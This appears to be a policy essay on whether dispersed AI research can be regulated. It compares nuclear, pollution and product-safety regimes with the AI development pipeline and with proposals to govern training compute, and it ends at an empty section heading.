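# Can dispersed AI research be regulated, and what can regulators target instead?

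## How regulators find a hazard, and how an AI model is made

Safety regulation is law that limits the harm industry and technology do to people who have little control over its source. It covers nuclear power stations, factory outfalls, medicines and cars, and for roughly a decade lawyers and governments have argued over how to extend it to artificial intelligence (AI). Whatever the technology, a regulator has to establish who creates the hazard and where, so that inspectors know where to go and injured people know whom to sue.

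Regulators could usually find the source of the hazards that shaped twentieth-century safety law. In 1985 the American lawyer Peter Huber called such a hazard a "public risk", meaning a threat to health or safety that is produced centrally or in mass, spreads widely, and is largely beyond the understanding or control of the people exposed to it. The attorney Matthew Scherer applied the term to AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He noted that early writers on public risk mostly had nuclear technology, environmental threats and mass-produced goods in mind. He expected AI to create many public risks too, but doubted that the old tools would fit them, since AI research needs little physical infrastructure and people scattered over many countries can take part in it.

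Those tools are either ex ante rules, which apply before any harm occurs, or ex post rules, which apply afterwards. Ex ante rules include licences, product approvals and inspections, and ex post rules are mainly penalties and liability to the injured. Ex post rules deter only those who expect to be found and to be able to pay, which is one reason no country leaves reactor safety to the courts alone.

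States have sometimes required approval in advance for reasons other than danger. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, compared the histories of several disruptive technologies and found prior licensing where a technology used a scarce or public resource, or where it threatened systemic harm or "deep regret", such as loss of life. Marconi demonstrated radio in 1896, an international conference on it met in Berlin ten years later, and the US Congress stepped in by 1910 because the spectrum had room for only so many stations. Copper wire had no such limit, and Congress left the telephone business alone for 34 years after Bell patented the telephone in 1876. Black and Murray argue that since the deregulation of the 1980s, public safety has replaced scarcity as the usual reason for requiring approval in advance, and that states let the market develop first where nobody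 sees a safety problem. They treat the internet as a warning, because governments held back and a handful of platforms ended up setting the rules.

### Nuclear sites and counted material

Nuclear law regulates the hazard by site. Under Britain's *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, no one may use a site to install or operate a reactor without a licence for that site, apart from reactors that propel a ship or other vehicle. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) looks for a suitable site and a competent organisation before granting a licence. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the licence must be in force before safety-related construction starts, which typically means before the builders pour the first structural concrete. ONR counts 36 licensed sites in Great Britain, few enough to list on one page with their operators.

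A list this short allows close supervision. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant, and in 2019 it spent about 6,814 inspection hours on each operating reactor site.

A site licence protects the neighbours from an accident but does less to stop a government from secretly taking material out of a civilian plant to build a bomb, so inspectors count the material itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" in its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* as the approximate amount with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% the fissile isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope.

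The inspection goal at a facility is based on these weights and has two parts. Inspectors must check enough to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more over an accounting period. They must also visit often enough to catch a diversion before the material could be made into a weapon component. The IAEA estimates that this conversion takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore check material more often the closer it is to weapon form. The full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, so inspectors can concentrate on a stage that few plants can perform rather than on mining.

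The threshold depends partly on the cost of inspections. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the international figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, at its member states' expense. In 2024, under the existing thresholds, IAEA staff carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

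Inspectors who count declared material at declared sites can miss a site that nobody declared. In the 1990s the IAEA had to overhaul its system after the discovery of hidden material and activities in states that had accepted full safeguards. A 1997 protocol gives inspectors more information and access, and the agency now assesses each state as a whole instead of plant by plant. Even a complete register doesn't help if inspectors can't enter the sites. In June 2026 the head of the agency reported that inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the Iranian facilities that military attacks had hit in June 2025. By then the agency had lost track of the nuclear material it once monitored there (IAEA, 2026).

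The nuclear industry also has scattered users. Hospitals, universities and factories hold radioactive sources, and the NRC counts 18,664 licensees of this kind, compared with 94 power reactors, though some figures on its page are several years old. Regulators apply a lighter version of the same method to these users. All of them need a licence, but the national tracking system follows only the two most dangerous categories of source, which include more than 76,000 items held by about 1,400 licensees. The NRC makes around 900 inspections of materials licensees a year, and each licensee gets a small fraction of the attention that a reactor site receives.

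### Pipes, fields and petrol

In the United States, the Clean Water Act of 1972 bans the discharge of pollutants from a "point source" without a permit. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, explains that the statute defines this term more narrowly than scientists do, as "any discernible, confined and discrete conveyance", such as a pipe, ditch, well or vessel. The permit limits what may leave each outlet. The operator samples its own discharge and files the results, which officials compare with the limits. Air law is similar. A plant that can emit 100 tons or more of a pollutant in a year generally needs a federal operating permit, so the requirement covers power stations but not kitchen stoves.

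Rain washes fertiliser, manure and pesticide off thousands of fields, with no single outlet for which regulators could require a permit. In *Pacific Coast Fed'n of Fishermen's Ass'ns, Inc. v. Adam Nickels*, a 2025 decision, the federal appeals court for the western states repeated its long-standing reading that Congress did not directly prohibit such runoff when it banned unpermitted discharges from point sources. The lack of an outlet is only part of the reason farm runoff escapes the ban. Water draining off irrigated land often runs through a ditch, which would otherwise count as a point source, but Congress expressly exempted it in 1977. It added an exemption for farm stormwater in 1987, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints US statutes. However, the definition of a point source includes a "concentrated animal feeding operation", so a farmer who confines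 enough animals in one place needs a permit, while a neighbour with cattle on open pasture does not.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore deals with runoff mainly through money and persuasion, such as grants, technical advice and help with fencing livestock away from streams. According to EPA's *Highlights of the Nonpoint Source Program* (2023), runoff and other diffuse sources pollute 85 per cent of the rivers and streams that officials have assessed and for which they have identified a possible cause of impairment. That share is high partly because permits cleaned up many of the pipes, which left the fields as the larger remaining problem. But EPA also ranks soil erosion and the runoff of nutrients and pesticides from agricultural land as the leading causes of poor water quality nationwide, and reports excess nutrients in about 46 per cent of rivers and streams.

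Lead pollution from petrol was at least as dispersed as farm runoff, yet the EPA successfully regulated it. By the early 1970s Americans drove more than a hundred million vehicles, each a small source of lead, but only a few hundred refineries made the fuel. The agency limited the average lead content of the petrol that refiners sold, which it could enforce without stopping drivers. In 1985 it ordered refiners to cut lead from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.1 grams by the start of the following year.

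From the 1975 model year, most new American cars had catalytic converters. Lead destroys these, so demand for unleaded fuel grew as the cars became more common. Some drivers still filled these cars with leaded petrol because it cost less, and the EPA found this hard to stop at the pump. This misuse was one of the agency's reasons for the 1985 cut.

The petrol rule worked because all fuel passed through a small number of refineries. Nitrogen fertiliser also comes from factories, but the factory is a poor place to control it because the same bag does little harm on one farm and pollutes a river from another, depending on soil, slope, season and how much the farmer spreads. Refiners could also remove lead and raise octane another way, whereas farmers cannot do without nitrogen. Regulating a dispersed hazard upstream therefore requires a narrow point in the supply chain and a harm that depends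 more on what leaves that point than on how people later use it.

### Goods and their makers

A kettle model with a bad thermostat may be in a million kitchens, so safety law targets the firm that made it. For the riskiest goods, the firm needs approval before it can sell them. Black and Murray give the example of medicines and medical devices, where prior approval is part of commercial development. In the United States, a drug company needs the regulator's clearance even earlier, before it gives an unapproved drug to human volunteers. This is one of the few settled examples of a licence requirement that applies to research.

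Most consumer goods are sold without any such permission. If a product turns out to be dangerous, regulators can press or order the manufacturer to recall it. The largest recall in American history covered about 67 million airbag inflators made by the Japanese supplier Takata, after some of them burst and threw metal fragments at drivers and passengers. The inflators were in cars all over the country, but the safety agency could deal with one supplier and about nineteen car makers. Finding the cars took far longer than finding the companies, and years later millions of vehicles still had the recalled inflators.

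Courts also impose strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product even if it took every reasonable care. The California Supreme Court established the rule in 1963, in the case of a man whose power tool had thrown a piece of wood at his forehead. The court reasoned in part that an injured person cannot inspect the factory, while the manufacturer can prevent defects or spread the cost over all its buyers. The rule works only if there is a manufacturer to hold liable. When the manufacturer is outside the European Union, European law treats whoever imports the product as its producer, so a claimant can sue the importer instead. Product liability does little about someone who builds a dangerous machine in a garage for private use, since that person sells nothing.

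### From code to a running model

An AI model of the kind now in wide use is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its makers choose the general form of the function, then have a computer adjust billions of numbers inside it until the outputs are right often enough, rather than writing rules for its behaviour. This work has several stages, which differ a good deal in what an inspector could see.

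Making an AI model begins with research and code. Researchers in companies, in universities and at home design the model and a procedure for adjusting it, test both on a small scale, and write the software. Much of the basic software is free to download, and many of the central ideas appeared in published papers. A new method may leave no trace beyond a file on a laptop. The largest companies are a partial exception, because they run so many experiments that this stage alone occupies thousands of their chips.

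The developer next needs data, which for a language model means an enormous quantity of text. Developers collect it from the web with automated programs, buy it from publishers, pay people to write it, or generate it with other models. They then break it into tokens, short pieces of words that the model handles as units. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B serves as the example for the rest of the process because Meta published unusually full figures when it released the model in July 2024, though newer systems have since far surpassed it. Its training text came to about 15.6 trillion tokens, or some 60 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token. Website owners can see the collecting programs in their server logs, and licensing deals leave contracts, but the finished collection fits on a few large hard drives that take up about as much room as a shoebox.

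The developer then trains the model in a training run, the computation that produces a model from data. The computer shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, measures the error, and shifts every adjustable number in the model slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across the whole collection. Compute is the computing power that training or running a model takes, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures how big a run was, while FLOP per second measures how fast the hardware is.

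A rule of thumb gives the size of a run from two quantities. For each token, each adjustable number takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the computer works out the correction, hence

total FLOP ≈ 6 × (adjustable numbers in the model) × (tokens of training text).

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which agrees with the total that Meta published. Meta trained it on Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. One chip would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 at once, which by the same arithmetic cuts the time to about ten weeks.

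So many firms have used the H100 that analysts began measuring the capacity of other chips and clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work.

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, or something close to it leaves a large physical trace. Sixteen thousand H100 chips together draw more than 11 megawatts, not counting cooling, networking and the rest of the servers. Someone has to buy the chips, house them and contract for the electricity, and each step leaves a record that names a company. Some laws therefore impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, much as air pollution law bases duties on tons of emissions. But a student can train a small model on a single chip in a day without leaving any sign outside the room.

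A newly trained language model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They show it examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its replies and adjust it to favour those that score well, and set it problems with checkable solutions so that it learns from success and failure. At this stage they also teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Since 2024 the leading developers have devoted a growing share of their compute to further training, particularly on mathematics and programming. Contractors in several countries may write and rate answers, which leaves payroll records and contracts. But further training can also be done elsewhere by someone other than the original developer. An outsider can adapt a finished model with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and one good desktop computer is enough for a small model.

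Training produces a set of adjusted numbers, the model weights, which are stored as an ordinary computer file. At two bytes each, the 405 billion weights of Meta's model take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without the training data, the research team or the cluster. If a thief removes 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store, an inspector can detect the loss by weighing what remains. But copying a weight file leaves the original unchanged, so the only evidence of the theft is whatever record of the transfer the owner's network kept.

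Release is the step in which a developer makes the model available to others. Most companies with frontier models keep the weights on their own or rented servers and sell access, through an app or through a connection that other firms build into their products. The developer then sees the requests and can block a customer or withdraw the model. Other companies let anyone download the weights, and their models are called open-weight. Meta's is one, subject to the terms of its licence. Its release left a public record, a dated web page with the company's name on it, but Meta cannot recall the model as the airbags were recalled, because it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. Some models are never released. A developer can use a finished model internally for months, and outsiders will learn of it only if the company or one of its employees tells them.

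The last stage is inference, which means running the trained model to get outputs. Each answer takes far less compute than training did, but a popular service can need as many chips as a training run to answer everyone at once. The operator of such a service has a data centre, customer accounts and logs of what people asked. When a model is open-weight, the evidence of its use is with whoever runs it. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B are too big for a home computer, but with each number reduced to one byte they fit on a single server with eight H100s, which a customer can rent by the hour. Smaller open-weight models can run offline on a laptop, where the only record of the questions and answers is on the user's own disk.

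## The case that AI research is too dispersed to regulate at its source

When Scherer wrote his article, a working AI project could still be a few people sharing code. He thought that both ex ante and ex post rules would work poorly for such projects. Officials might never find the people building the hazard, and courts might be unable to trace an injury to someone who should have foreseen it, since the machine acts on its own. He attributed most of the ex ante difficulty to the way people do AI research, which he called discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque. Each of these traits hinders a different part of a regulator's job.

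### Scherer's four features

Research is discreet when it needs little visible infrastructure. Scherer points out that the hazards of the twentieth century came from expensive plants, which hardly anyone could build in secret. Outside government, only large corporations could create most of these hazards, and the people who ran a plant had to work there. He contrasted this with AI, drawing on *Accelerating AI* (2010) by John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University. McGinnis was answering Bill Joy, formerly chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had urged societies to give up technologies that might produce machines beyond human control. McGinnis argued that nobody could verify compliance with a treaty to give them up. A nuclear bomb takes relatively few technologies and a large infrastructure that hardly any group other than a state can afford, whereas there are many routes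 to AI, and people can research it "in a garage" or in institutions "no richer than colleges". He doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents, "at least at current levels of technology", and concluded that the United States should fund research on safe AI instead of restricting the field.

Scherer, who dates McGinnis's essay to 2009, thought it had if anything exaggerated the resources needed for AI research. He argued that anyone with a fairly modern computer, or even a smartphone, and an internet connection could contribute to an AI project from a garage, a dormitory or the lobby of a train station. The argument somewhat blurs contributing to a project with completing one, which takes much more. But it is sound for contributions, because no regulator could list all the places they might come from, the way Britain's nuclear regulator lists its licensed sites.

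Research is diffuse when the people working on one component are far apart. They need not belong to the same organisation, or to any. Scherer's example is scikit-learn, an open-source library of machine-learning code that anyone may use and alter. By 18 April 2015, users had made more than 18,000 changes to it. On 2 April, nine people made nineteen changes. According to their profile pages, two were in Switzerland, two in France, one in the United States and one in India. The others gave no location.

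Such a group is hard to regulate because a national authority can give orders only to people within its jurisdiction. The contributors have no contract with one another, so those who receive the orders cannot bind the rest. Scherer expected that one country's rules for its own citizens might make little difference to the project, and for the same reason he expected little from a single American state's laws. He thought a comprehensive treaty was unlikely unless national systems already existed or governments strongly agreed that AI threatened a global catastrophe. A commentary on his article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) ranks diffuseness and opacity as probably the most serious of the four problems. Diffuse research calls for worldwide coordination, and the record on climate change and nuclear proliferation is not encouraging.

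The scikit-learn example has weaknesses. Scherer could count the changes because GitHub, the website that hosts the project, records each one publicly, so an outsider can monitor scikit-learn more easily than most factories. As in most large open-source projects, a few maintainers decide which changes go in, and an authority could at least talk to them. A library of standard statistical tools also does no harm until someone builds something with it, and by then the responsible person may be quite easy to identify.

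AI research is discrete, meaning that people can design the parts of an AI system in different places and at different times without coordinating. Few developers, if any, write a whole system themselves. Developers combine free code from several libraries with finished components bought from companies that usually keep the code to themselves, and run everything on hardware from other manufacturers. Often the people who write a library have no way of knowing who will use it.

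When an AI system is assembled from components designed by different people, it is hard to decide whom to blame if it injures someone. The faulty component may be older than the project that used it, and a court may hesitate to say that its designer, working years earlier in another country, could have foreseen the accident. There may also be too many possible defendants for the court to divide the damages easily.

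Systems that learn after their release add to the problem, because their behaviour depends partly on experience that their designers could not predict. Scherer gives the example of C-Path, a program for analysing breast cancer samples. Researchers using it found that the supportive tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prospects better than the cancer cells did, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Designers build such systems partly to produce surprises like this. But if a court decided that nobody could have foreseen a harmful surprise, the victim might have no one to sue. The IEET commentary treats this as a minor difficulty. The law already has strict liability, as well as vicarious liability, which makes some people liable for what others do, as employers are for their employees. Legislators could extend both to AI.

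A system is opaque when its maker can keep its inner workings secret and outsiders cannot easily work them out from the finished product. Scherer contrasts AI systems with cars, which have about 30,000 parts. Car designers, parts suppliers and mechanics all understand how those parts interact, so a trained person who opens the bonnet can usually find the fault. Someone who builds an AI system from proprietary components may be unable to look inside them, and defects can get past both the firms that resell the system and their customers. Opacity makes defects harder to find even when the regulator knows where the developer is and has the right to enter the building.

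Scherer also concluded that large companies could move AI development abroad if they found the rules at home too intrusive, because the work needed little space and relatively cheap infrastructure. He thought that many would, given the competitive value of progress in AI. He offered no case of a firm that had done so, and in 2016 there could hardly have been one, because almost no country had AI rules to escape. The support he cites is a passage by Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer, who argued that a law against human-level AI only ensures that somebody else gets it first. That argument is about rivals and doesn't show whether companies relocate.

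### Large firms and large computers

The prediction about moving abroad also assumes cheap infrastructure, an assumption that Scherer himself went on to question. He gives as much reason to doubt the argument from dispersal as to accept it, and he concludes that effective regulation should be possible. Courts had long ago worked out how to divide liability among the makers of a car's components, so he did not regard discreteness as new. Legislators could reduce opacity by requiring companies to publish the code and specifications of the AI systems they sell, or by offering tax incentives or limited liability to firms that were open about their systems. (Limited liability is also the reward in his own proposal, a certification scheme for AI.)

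Discreet and diffuse research looked harder to deal with. But he observed that the important systems might well come from large companies, even though people could build AI in dormitories. Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics firms it bought in two years. IBM, Facebook and Microsoft also had significant projects. These companies had more money and skilled staff than any group of volunteers. If they stayed ahead, the most significant AI would come from the same kind of organisation as the hazards of the twentieth century, and regulators and courts would know where to find it.

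He thought this especially likely if progress turned out to depend on computing power. As evidence, he cited an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, some thirty times as many as the fastest supercomputer of 2015. Governments, state-owned enterprises, large research institutions and large corporations ran most of the world's leading supercomputers. If that continued, he wrote, they might for many years be the only ones able to build "strong" AI, meaning machines with a general human capacity for thought.

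Progress did depend on computing power, though for reasons that had little to do with the comparison with the brain. Developers found that models of the same general kind improved when trained with more compute, and they kept adding it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold over 13 years. McGinnis had expected capacity to follow Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years, which gives a 90-fold to 400-fold increase over 13 years. Developers made up the difference with specialised chips, longer training runs and far more chips. The 16,000 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B could in principle carry out 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, sixteen times the figure that Scherer quoted for the brain,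 though at a lower precision than the supercomputer rankings use. Few colleges could buy such a machine. McGinnis's premise, which he had limited to the technology of the time, has failed for frontier models but still holds for much other research.

Regulators who can find a company cannot necessarily control it. Scherer noted that money buys influence in legislatures, agencies and courts, and the IEET commentary weighs the lobbying power of the big technology firms against the convenience of having only a few to regulate. *Digital Disintegration*, an article on rivalry between states over AI, overstates the problem when it describes a handful of companies that control access to critical AI technologies and "operate beyond the reach of domestic regulation". Its own examples include export controls on advanced chips, which governments use to restrict whom companies may sell to.

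### People, code and chips

People who say that AI research is dispersed may mean that the researchers and their code are scattered, or that the hardware is. Both are true of the student in the dormitory, whose own laptop does the work. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) distinguish data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to share, from chips, which are physical objects from an "extremely concentrated supply chain". A programmer can start a training run in a data centre on another continent, so finding the programmer would not bring an inspector any closer to the chips. But a regulator who cannot follow the researchers may still be able to find the machines, much as the EPA regulated refineries instead of drivers, although this helps only until someone copies the finished model.

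The four features have not held up equally well since 2016. Discreetness no longer describes training a frontier model, but it still describes inventing a new training method, training a small model or adapting an open-weight one. It also describes large companies' internal use of unreleased models, which Scherer did not discuss.

Work on the shared software that everyone builds on is still usually dispersed. But the people who train a frontier model mostly work for one company and depend on its chips, so an order to the company affects all of them, wherever they live.

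Discreteness has increased. In 2015 the ready-made part was a library or a bought program, and today it is often a whole trained model. A small firm may take one company's open-weight model, train it further on answers bought from another, and connect it to a third company's search engine. If the result harms a customer, it is even harder to know whom to blame than in Scherer's examples.

Scherer was mostly worried about secrecy, which publication would cure. AI is now opaque in a different way. Meta published its model's weights, but nobody, including Meta, can tell by reading them what the model will do with an unusual request. Publication usefully lets outsiders test a model. But unlike a mechanic, who can open a gearbox and see the broken tooth, they have to look for defects by trying a great many inputs, and they can miss the one that matters.

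Nobody knows how long the hardware will stay concentrated. Ansari thinks control is practicable because so few firms make advanced chips, but that the window for it is already narrowing. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, disputes that chips are a permanent chokepoint, citing algorithms that adapt to scarcity, gaps in the enforcement of export controls and a growing grey market. Neither concludes that governments should leave compute alone.

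### Mueller and the limits of the category

Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that "AI" is only a label for what people do with a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software, so an AI regulator has no separate object to regulate. In his view, every problem that people now attribute to AI arose earlier, as computing and the internet developed. Governing intelligent applications in general would require controlling chips, cloud services, data, networks and software together, and no single state has authority over all of them. He adds that the attempt would considerably restrict free expression, competition and freedom to experiment.

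In 2025 Mueller matched five proposals for governing AI to the parts of distributed computing, by which he means the world's computers and the networks that join them. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he concludes that governing AI would mean "total control of distributed computing", and that governments should make rules for specific applications of machine learning instead. Distributed training, in which one organisation trains a model across several distant sites, is much narrower.

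Part of Mueller's objection is that AI is hard to define. Scherer looked for a definition that regulators could use and did not find one. If AI means a machine that works towards a goal, a stamping machine may qualify. What counts as intelligence also changes, since people stopped treating chess as a sign of it once computers could beat the best human players. Scherer settled for defining AI as machines that do what would require intelligence in a human, and admitted that this was circular. Mueller takes the vagueness as a reason to abandon the category. The IEET commentary treats it as less of a problem, since legislators already regulate energy, medicine and transport, none of which has a precise boundary.

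The strength of Mueller's argument depends on how much a regulator wants to control. Preventing every harmful use of machine learning would require something like the powers he describes, and he is right to fear them. Most regulators have narrower goals. A rule for training runs above some very large amount of compute would affect a few companies and leave other computing alone, just as air permits don't cover kitchen stoves. Mueller could answer that such a rule becomes less effective when someone copies the weights, or when developers learn to get the same results with less compute, and that regulators will then ask for controls on networks and software as well. That prediction is harder to dismiss than the claim that AI does not exist.

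Mueller also thinks that people exaggerate the danger. In *The Myth of AGI*, he traces the fear of artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most intellectual work, to three related fallacies. His opponents could accept much of what he says about the drawbacks of sweeping controls and still favour some of them, because they think the danger is greater than he does.

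The economist Jason Potts reaches a similar position in *Governing Hyperobjects*. He borrows the word "hyperobject" from the philosopher Timothy Morton, who uses it for things so widely spread in space and time that nobody can see them whole, such as global warming. Potts argues that AI is a hyperobject and that regulation cannot contain it, because regulators need bounded objects and people who are clearly responsible for them. He would rely on rules that communities make for themselves and build into software. But he concedes that any particular model in use is an ordinary object that regulators can target. For most purposes, that is enough. Many governments already take this approach to climate change, regulating individual sources such as power stations and cars, with mixed success.

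### The people who want dispersal

Some developers want AI to be hard to control from any one place. They hope to train and run models on computers that many independent people contribute, so that no company owns the result. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this decentralised training. They distinguish it from distributed training, in which large companies already split a run between several data centres but keep control of the machines. Decentralised training would disperse control too, making large projects discreet and diffuse in Scherer's sense.

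By mid-2025 the start-ups in this field had trained only fairly small models over the internet, but six of them had raised about $145 million in venture capital, according to Kryś and colleagues. That includes $50 million for Nous Research and $43 million for Gensyn. The total is less than a third of what Google paid for DeepMind in 2014. The start-ups say they aim to produce open, collectively owned models that can rival the leading commercial products.

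One argument for decentralised AI training is privacy. The world's private conversations, car sensor readings and security camera recordings contain far more data than the public material on which companies now train their models, but the owners are reluctant to hand them over. A decentralised system could learn from this data without collecting it in one place. Developers could then make models that suit a particular place or person, and countries could cooperate on a model while each kept its own data at home. These benefits are plausible, but they do not require a network without a leader, because a single company can also coordinate training on data that stays where it is. The owner of a recording is also often not the person in it. If a shop trains a model on its own camera footage, the AI company never receives the footage, but this does little to protect the customers' privacy.

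The argument about power is stronger. If a few firms own all the capable models, they decide who may use them and at what price, and the people and countries that come to depend on those firms could lose economic and political influence. Cheap, collectively owned models would give them an alternative. Open-weight models already provide some of this, but only while companies choose to release them. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training could matter most if those companies stopped releasing their weights.

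When nobody controls a network, its users don't depend on a company's decisions, but there is also nobody a court or regulator can order to switch it off. According to Kryś and colleagues, people in the field recognise this problem and have found no clear solution.

Decentralised training may not weaken the largest companies much. They would still benefit from their vast numbers of chips and could quickly adopt any useful method that smaller projects invented, so Kryś and colleagues expect them to keep their lead. The more likely result is a larger supply of models somewhat behind the frontier, made by developers whom regulators cannot easily find, alongside those of the few large companies that regulators can already find.

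## The case for regulating computing power

People who want governments to regulate compute accept Scherer's point that researchers and code are scattered. They propose to regulate the machines instead.

The fullest case for regulating computing power is still the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. They agreed that governments could do a great deal by controlling compute, but disagreed about how much of this they should do.

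### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes so much equipment. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that Amazon had announced, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A determined owner could put such a cluster underground, but nobody was known to have done so with an AI supercomputer when the paper was written.

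Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds the hardware can stop other people from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. A chip that is busy with one customer's work cannot do another's at the same time. Nobody can withdraw an algorithm this way once it is published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.

Officials can measure compute by counting chips and looking up the speed of each type on the maker's data sheet. Talent is much harder to measure, and regulating researchers directly would soon conflict with their rights to privacy and free association.

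The supply chain is also concentrated. The paper's market figures date from 2020 to 2023, when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC relied on, and Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of the graphics processors in data centres. Nvidia's share matters less now because, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, Google and Amazon fill their data centres with chips of their own design. But TSMC makes most of those chips too.

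Sastry and colleagues rate finished models as hard to detect and quantify, so controls on compute are most useful before training ends. Even then, an inspector who finds every chip learns only how much computing the owner could have done. The inspector needs the owner's records to learn what the chips were used for, and most data centres do a good deal of work unrelated to AI.

### The size of a training run

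A short calculation gives the number of chips that a training run needs:

chips ≈ total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training)

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. If a real run achieves 35 per cent of that speed, which is a reasonable guess, one chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which European law imposes extra duties, therefore takes about 3,300 chips for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 33,000.

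An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The smaller run needs about 4.2 megawatts for its servers and the larger one about 42. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment and a further 20 to 40 per cent for cooling and power losses, bringing the totals to 6 or 7 megawatts and roughly 58 to 67 megawatts. The average American home uses a little over a kilowatt, so the smaller run uses about as much power as 5,000 homes and the larger about as much as 50,000 homes.

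A developer who can wait 300 days for a training run needs only a third of the chips. Newer technology also reduces the power required. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the latest chips do the work of an H100 for little more than half the power. With both improvements, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about two megawatts, which a tenant could get in a small part of an ordinary commercial data centre.

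The leading companies build on a different scale. Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest AI data centres in late 2026 were:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment (MW) | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (used by Anthropic) | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (used by OpenAI) | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
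| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

If a single training run could use all of Colossus 2 at 35 per cent utilisation, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over a day. The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have a total power capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, which is nearly twice New York City's peak electricity demand.

### How outsiders find a data centre

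These estimates come from Epoch AI, an institute with no inspection powers. Its *Methodology* describes how analysts start from news reports, company announcements and databases, then buy satellite pictures of the likely area. Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. Analysts look for rows of fans, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. When they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

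Analysts estimate a data centre's power use from its cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Air-quality permits have also become one of the better sources of information on AI, because backup generators burn diesel and their owner normally needs a permit that lists them.

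Epoch AI thinks four in five of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. It has made mistakes, such as calculating an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin after confusing two types of cooling equipment. The larger weakness is coverage, as Epoch AI estimates that its database holds about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI may miss sites below 100 megawatts, struggles with Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans, and often cannot tell which AI company is renting the space. Satellite pictures are therefore good evidence about the frontier but poor evidence about a training run of 10²⁵ or even 10²⁶ FLOP, which needs well under 100 megawatts.

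Governments have better sources, since electricity companies meter every large customer. Ansari considers power monitoring already usable for spotting big clusters. But meter readings alone cannot show whether a cluster is training AI or simulating the climate, and he found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Small training runs are hard to spot because they draw little power. BLOOM, a language model released by an international group of researchers in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training.

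### Duties on developers and data-centre owners

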